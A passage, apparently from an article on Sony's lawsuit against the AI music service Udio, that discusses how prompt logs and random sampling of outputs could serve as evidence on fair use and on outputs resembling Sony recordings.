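The logs could be some of the most useful evidence on fair use because they record what people ask Udio to make. If a large share of prompts describe a particular artist, Sony can argue that customers use the service as a substitute for that artist's music. If most people write songs for birthdays or set their own lyrics to music, Udio will have better evidence that it serves a different purpose. The logs alone can't show whether anyone listened to less of Sony's music as a result.

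A random sample is good for measuring common uses, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose one output in 100,000 closely resembled a recording on Sony's list of 333. A sample of 10,000 outputs would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If the list were 90 times as long, with the same rate of resemblance for each recording, the same sample would contain about nine such outputs. Sony can partly make up for the shorter list by using prompts that target its own artists, as the labels did before they sued. Those tests show what Udio's model can produce, but they don't measure how often customers ask for it.
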